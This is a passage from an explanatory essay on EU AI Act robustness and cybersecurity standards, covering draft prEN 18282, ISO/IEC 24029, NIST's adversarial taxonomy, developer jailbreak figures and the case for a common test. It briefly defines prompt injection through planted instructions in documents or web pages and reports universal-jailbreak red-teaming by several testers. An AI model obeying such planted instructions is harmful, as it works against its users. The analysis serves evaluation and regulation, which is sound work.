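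### What the Commission asked for

The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. For accuracy, the standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. For robustness and cybersecurity, the request mostly calls for standards that cover everything in paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article 15, and it doesn't require a minimum robust accuracy.

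The request also ties the standards to the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. That definition is sensible for most products, but accepted practice in adversarial testing has been unreliable. The defences at ICLR 2018 had all passed peer review, which is a fair indication of what was accepted at the time, and Athalye and colleagues broke most of them soon afterwards. A standard could meet the Commission's definition and still require testing with an attack that researchers already know how to beat.

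### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is meant to put the rule on adversarial examples into practice. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition gives no norm and no limit on the perturbation's size. It also doesn't fit most jailbreaks, since an attacker may write the whole prompt from scratch. However, the draft separately defines prompt injection as an attack that puts instructions into a system's input to change its behaviour, either directly or through a document or web page that the system reads.

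The testing chapter has clauses on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. These are parts of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues said in 2019 should accompany every defence. Another clause covers the events in a system's life that should trigger testing.

The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set detailed limits for different kinds of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may also use another measure instead, provided they justify this in their technical documentation. The draft gives no guarantee against all attacks, which is realistic, but it leaves much of the judgement to the provider and whoever checks the provider's work.

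### ISO/IEC 24029 and the NIST taxonomy

International standards on robustness include the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2021), is a technical report subtitled "Overview". Europe adopted the report unchanged in December 2023, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the report's scope as background on existing methods.

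Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, summarise its three groups of methods:

- **Statistical methods** measure how far performance drops compared with an unaltered set of test data.
- **Formal methods** prove that a property holds, usually under restrictive assumptions.
- **Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

The report also lists performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but it doesn't prescribe a measure, an attack or a budget. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. If that definition is taken literally, no network in the RobustBench ranking is robust. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy drops from 93.7% to 73.7% under small changes to the images.

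Part 2 covers formal methods, which certified accuracy relies on. The user has to choose which property to prove, including the set of changes it covers, so the standard doesn't set the perturbation budget either. Europe had not adopted it as of November 2025.

Tamponi and colleagues expected a third part to cover adversarial robustness and changes in the data. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, explains how to use statistical methods, which it presents as a way to explore a network's possible inputs widely. Wide exploration suits accidental faults but provides much weaker evidence about attackers, because random sampling can easily miss a failure that a directed search would find.

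The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, whose current edition dates from 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples fall under evasion attacks, while attacks on generative models, including prompt injection, have their own branch. The taxonomy helps testers describe attacks consistently, but it doesn't specify which attack to run, what budget to use or what score is good enough.

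### Developers' own figures

These unfinished European standards cover high-risk systems, not general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for those models, according to the European Parliament briefing. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Tamponi and colleagues consider the code, like the Act, too vague about what robustness means and how to assess it. Developers therefore largely choose their own tests and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models.

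OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 shows how hard it is to use such figures outside the original test. After repairs, the best attack from OpenAI's automated search no longer worked. This is good evidence that the repairs stopped that attack, but much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks a new search might find.

Before the repairs, that attack had worked on only 10% of cyber tasks, so it would have counted as a failure in FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute also looked for universal jailbreaks, but with access that real attackers don't have. None of the three results can be converted into another.

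FAR.AI's results for different companies are easier to compare because the same testers used the same method and success rule on each model. The results still apply only to that method, and they reflect each company's safeguards as well as its model.

### The argument over a common test

One argument for a mandatory common test is that nearly all the voluntarily reported scores that Croce and Hein re-tested were too high. Legal requirements that let providers choose their own test may make this problem worse, because a provider whose product depends on the result has more reason than a researcher to choose an easy one.

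Accountability is the other main reason. Tamponi and colleagues warn that general standards leave so much room for interpretation that providers could comply only superficially. They want standards to set clear requirements for choosing the changes to test, the metrics and the thresholds. With such requirements, an authority could repeat a provider's test and challenge the result.

But they don't want the same test for everyone. They compare two published medical image classifiers, both convolutional networks. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, with six adversarial attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers expected differences between patients rather than deliberate attacks, so they trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Requiring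 AutoAttack for both would not have measured the second classifier's main risk.

A fixed attack also becomes outdated, and developers can fit their defences to it. If a rule had required 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure would have passed with 63.6% under AutoAttack and failed with 46.8% under Lee and Kim's attack. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues wanted testers to design attacks for each new defence. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

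A rule based on certified accuracy would not become outdated in this way, because no later attack can lower a validly certified figure. But it would be very demanding, since the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is only about 40%. For jailbreaks, there is no agreed attack budget to certify against.

A standard also has to do more than name an attack, because different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. Cinà and colleagues found this with Auto-PGD, and they warn against relying on ready-made attacks in regulatory settings without checking them first. Some implementations they tested crashed under certain conditions or handled labels incorrectly. A common test would have to specify the code, its settings and the number of queries, and someone would have to maintain it.

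Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise. General standards would set the principles and terms, and standards for each field would list the relevant risks. The standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of recommended tests, which could change more quickly than the standards. Providers could suggest new methods, but these would only be informative until an official update. Providers would also test systems in sandboxes, which are controlled trials that national authorities supervise.

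This would deal with ageing better than a fixed test, but it would make results from different years harder to compare unless the collection also kept the old tests. It would also let providers propose the methods used to judge their own systems, which is useful when they know their systems' weaknesses but risky if they favour attacks their defences already resist. RobustBench partly addresses both problems by running the same basic attack on every entry and also accepting stronger attacks from outsiders.

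Outsiders can do this only if they can read the test. Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions of robustness partly because copyright restricts access to standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the European Commission acknowledged in its request that people may ask for access to the new ones. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
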